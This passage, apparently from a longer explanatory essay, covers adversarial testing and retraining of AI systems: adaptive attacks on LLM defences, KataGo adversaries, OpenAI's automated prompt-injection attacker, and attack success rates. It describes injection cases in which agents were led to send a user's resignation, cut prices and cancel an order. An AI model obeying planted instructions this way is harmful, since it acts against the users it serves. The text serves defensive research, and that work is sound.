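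Even a 10,000-step attack is cheap. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts its cost at about $200. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the number of steps needed might rise or fall, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of which happens. Results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are therefore a weak guide to the cost of attacking much larger ones.

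## Attacking the trained model afresh and retraining it

A developer chooses its held-out attacks before training, but a real attacker can experiment on the finished model before choosing one. Suppose the payments company's detector passed its held-out test partly because it had learned to treat payments made at night as suspicious. A fraudster who notices this can wait until morning to make a payment. The held-out attacks would not have included this tactic unless the company had guessed what its detector would learn.

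The company therefore has to attack the finished detector again, with attackers that can adapt to it. It makes sense to start with the cheaper tests:

1. Freeze the detector and train new attackers against it. Some should start from scratch, because an attacker left over from training may stick to methods that the detector already knows. Others can start from the strongest old attacker, which usually takes less computation.
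2. Give the attackers more computation than they had in training. The company can double the number of queries or search steps several times and record the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage. If the ASR is still rising at the largest budget, a richer attacker would do better.
3. Repeat the attacks at several access levels with the same allowed changes. If an attacker who sees only answers beats one who has the weights, gradient masking is a likely reason.
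4. Ask people to break the detector, and tell them how it works. Their time is expensive, so they should look for what the automated attackers missed.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, drawing on gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. They assumed levels of access ranging from the full weights to final answers only. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

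Three of the 12 defences relied on training the model with examples of attacks. Against Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, and on every harmful request tried against circuit breaking.

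Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early adversarial training on images, where models learned to resist weak or precomputed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. They argue that only running the search for attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack that the search covers. The three defences don't test this claim for language models, because none of them keeps searching for new attacks as self-play does. A fourth defence, Data Sentinel, shows why it matters which attacks the search covers. Its developers trained a detector of injected instructions with a min-max objective, but a new attacker still got past it in every case.

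As a group, people did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the best of hundreds of people with a single search, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the search.

The success rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They are also a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to break each defence, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of it, to test whether each defence could fail at all. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacker that learns from an automatic grader may find answers that fool the grader instead of the defence.

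### Nine rounds of training in Go

The board game Go is a favourable setting for repeated retraining because the attacker can make only legal moves and the winner is clear. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, also plays far better than people. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. When the adversary wins, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the whole ring is about to be captured.

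KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further against the new version, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, it won 92% of games. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

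Tseng and colleagues then tried to use up the supply of attacks by repeating the following steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. The adversary is frozen and plays in 18% of the games, and KataGo plays itself in the rest.
2. Freeze KataGo, and train the adversary against it until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or compute gradients, so it had partial access.

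The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. New adversaries won much more often, though how often depended on the number of positions KataGo examined before each move. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

| Adversary | Computation, as a share of the defender's | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
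| Last in the series, trained against the final KataGo | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| New, from an early version of the original adversary | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| The same new adversary | Under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

The training did make KataGo harder to beat. The new adversary won almost no games when KataGo searched more, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo at the same search level. But a developer who tested only with the earlier adversaries would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

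All the adversaries in the series, and the new one, used some version of the ring. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, but these variations matter little to a human player. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. Replacing its network with a vision transformer didn't help either. An adversary beat that version in 78% of games.

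Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The researchers suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, which would require a way to find attacks with less computation.

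### OpenAI's loop for a browser agent

Companies have started to run a similar cycle on products already in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Anything the agent reads could contain an indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive.

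The cycle works as follows:

1. A language model, trained by reinforcement learning as an attacker, writes a possible injection.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on it and returns everything the agent did, along with its private reasoning.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and tries again several times before submitting a final version. Its successes and failures then become training signals for the attacker.
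4. OpenAI trains the agent on the strongest attacks, giving priority to those that currently work, and releases the new version.
5. Staff also use the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards. If they see outsiders using a new technique, they can add it to the cycle.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps. The post contains no success rates from before or after retraining, so it's evidence that the attacker found real failures but not that the agent became harder to attack.

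### Whether the attacker should see more than outsiders do

OpenAI hides the agent's private reasoning from users but lets its own attacker read it, to give that attacker a head start on outsiders. Without it, the attacker learns very little from a failed attack on a long task. It might learn that the agent didn't send money, for example, but not whether the agent overlooked the instruction, noticed the trick or nearly complied. The football agents that Casper and colleagues trained also learned faster when they could see inside their opponent.

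The extra access helps the attacker search for attacks but doesn't change what it can submit. The final attack is still text on a page or in an email, which an outsider could have written. This makes the attack better training material than one no outsider could carry out, such as a malware example that wouldn't run.

The disadvantage is that the attacker's success rate no longer estimates the risk from outsiders, who might need far more attempts to find the same text. The developer may also spend training on failures that nobody else would find and miss some that are easy to find without the reasoning. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, the search with the least access was the most successful. The developer can check for missed failures by running a second attacker that sees only what outsiders see and uses the same amount of computation. If it finds kinds of failure that the first one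 missed, the training needs both attackers.

OpenAI's later attacker, *GPT-Red*, works under a mixture of these conditions. It can change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, and it has a limited number of queries. It usually sees the user's latest message, often the probabilities of the defender's tokens, and sometimes the defender's whole record. In an experiment with another attacker, using feedback to revise the prompt after each reply succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

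In a copy of an earlier public challenge, *GPT-Red* found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that human testers did better than a different automated search. The change suggests that the best automated attackers have improved, although OpenAI built both the attacker and the test. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent. Its attacks then worked on the real machine, where they made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

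### Results from 2026

Developers report a new model's safety tests in a system card. The table gives results on indirect prompt injection for two models released in 2026, each compared with an earlier model from the same company. Gray Swan is a security firm that collects such attacks through public competitions.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | ASR, earlier model | ASR, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
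| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the third comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article on Anthropic's card. The article also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%.

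In an outside comparison from 2025, Gray Swan measured prompt injection success rates of up to 92% against a group of models that included GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Results from different cards aren't directly comparable, even when the test has the same name. OpenAI reports an ASR of 27.0% over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Anthropic's figure for the same model and number of attempts, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), is 20.0%. The companies may have selected different attacks or used different settings. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so the improvement to 8.5%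 may not come from training alone.

The number of attempts also matters. In Anthropic's figures, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, not the observed 20%. The gap is probably there because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who can choose the scenario will succeed more often than the average.

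OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then tested GPT-5.6 Sol against the same attacker. The model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. KataGo likewise faced the adversaries from its own training. GPT-Red is a harder opponent than those frozen adversaries because it can change its approach after each reply, but a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a better test. The low average could also hide a weak spot. One class of direct injection, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%".

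OpenAI went further with Astra. Its fixed tests used jailbreaks, which try to get harmful help from the model, and an attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over several turns and that it says were quite different from those in training. A model passed these adaptive tests only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, which is some evidence that its robustness transfers to new attackers. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, by contrast, came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

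### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

A model that resists today's attackers may fail once they can run longer searches. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much computation attackers and defenders need. They tested two families of language models, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with a definite right answer, such as recognising spam. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacks from the pool and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

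They then worked out how much computation $A$ an attacker needs for an ASR of 2% when the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the trend is roughly a straight line:

$$\log A = c + s \log D$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size in the spam test. If $s$ is 0.5, for example, and the defender uses four times as much compute, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep the same ASR. An attacker who also uses four times as much will therefore succeed more often. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage against an attack it hadn't used in training.

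The slope describes how the computation used for attack and defense grows, not which is larger. In one example, an attack using a millionth of the computation of a model's original training succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used about ten times as much computation as that attack reduced its success rate to below 10%. The defender does this training once, while an attacker may need a new search for every message. But if one successful text works in many conversations, the attacker can reuse it without searching again.

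Larger models improved the defender's position. They needed fewer attacked examples to learn from, and although each training step took more compute, so did each step of an attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust.

Model size also helped against some new attacks but not others. The training attacks added text to the end of a prompt. When the attacker put the text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more of it. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

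These results are limited because most of the models were classifiers and the training used GCG, which takes a lot of compute to find attacks. Howe and colleagues note that searches needing less compute, such as attacks on a model's activations, might improve the slope for the defender.

The evidence from Go is similarly mixed. The retrained KataGo took little compute to beat at one level of search but was much harder to beat at a higher one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* had found that each gain in win rate took more compute against a retrained KataGo than against an undefended one. It suggested that much more adversarial training might make attacks impractical by raising the compute they need.

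Newer results from companies are more encouraging but harder to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it used for some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new GPT model. OpenAI also reports that the models' ordinary abilities did not get worse. But these results don't show how much computation a new attacker would need to break each model, so a developer can't use them to calculate Howe and colleagues' slope.

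### When to retrain and when to use other safeguards

Once a fresh attack succeeds, the company can retrain the detector, change something around it, or both. Retraining suits failures that have a common pattern and a clear correct answer, such as a new way of splitting payments that the detector should flag. The company can then generate many examples of the pattern to train on. Afterwards it has to train another attacker, because the detector has now been trained against the one that found the failure.

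Retraining is worth repeating as long as each round makes the next attack take noticeably more computing. Suppose a new attacker needs 100 hours of computing to reach an ASR of 10% before retraining, 180 hours after one round and 185 after two. The second round added only five hours, so a third round of the same kind probably won't help. The company would do better to look for a different simulated attacker or add a safeguard outside the model. It should also stop retraining if the model starts to handle honest payments worse.

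Retraining can't fix every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to further train the classifiers that monitor its systems. If the payments company finds that its website sometimes skips the detector, making the detector more robust won't fix that.

Other safeguards are necessary when even one successful attack would do too much harm. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker with about 330 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A company whose agent can transfer money could require the user to confirm every large transfer, or not give the agent that power. Limiting attempts also helps, but not against someone who can perfect the attack on another model first.

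Safeguards can have a larger effect than a more robust model. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards cut these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, so Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards was more robust than Opus 4.5 without them. The previous safeguards had reduced Opus 4.5's rate only to 7.6%.

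A persistent attacker can often get past safeguards too. VentureBeat reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters that try to detect malicious text. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth, though they still consider such filters useful for stopping less skilled attackers. The company therefore needs to run its fresh attacks on the whole system, and also on the detector alone to see how much protection remains if a safeguard fails.

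None of these outside safeguards protects a leaked copy, so a developer that expects its weights to leak can't rely on them alone.
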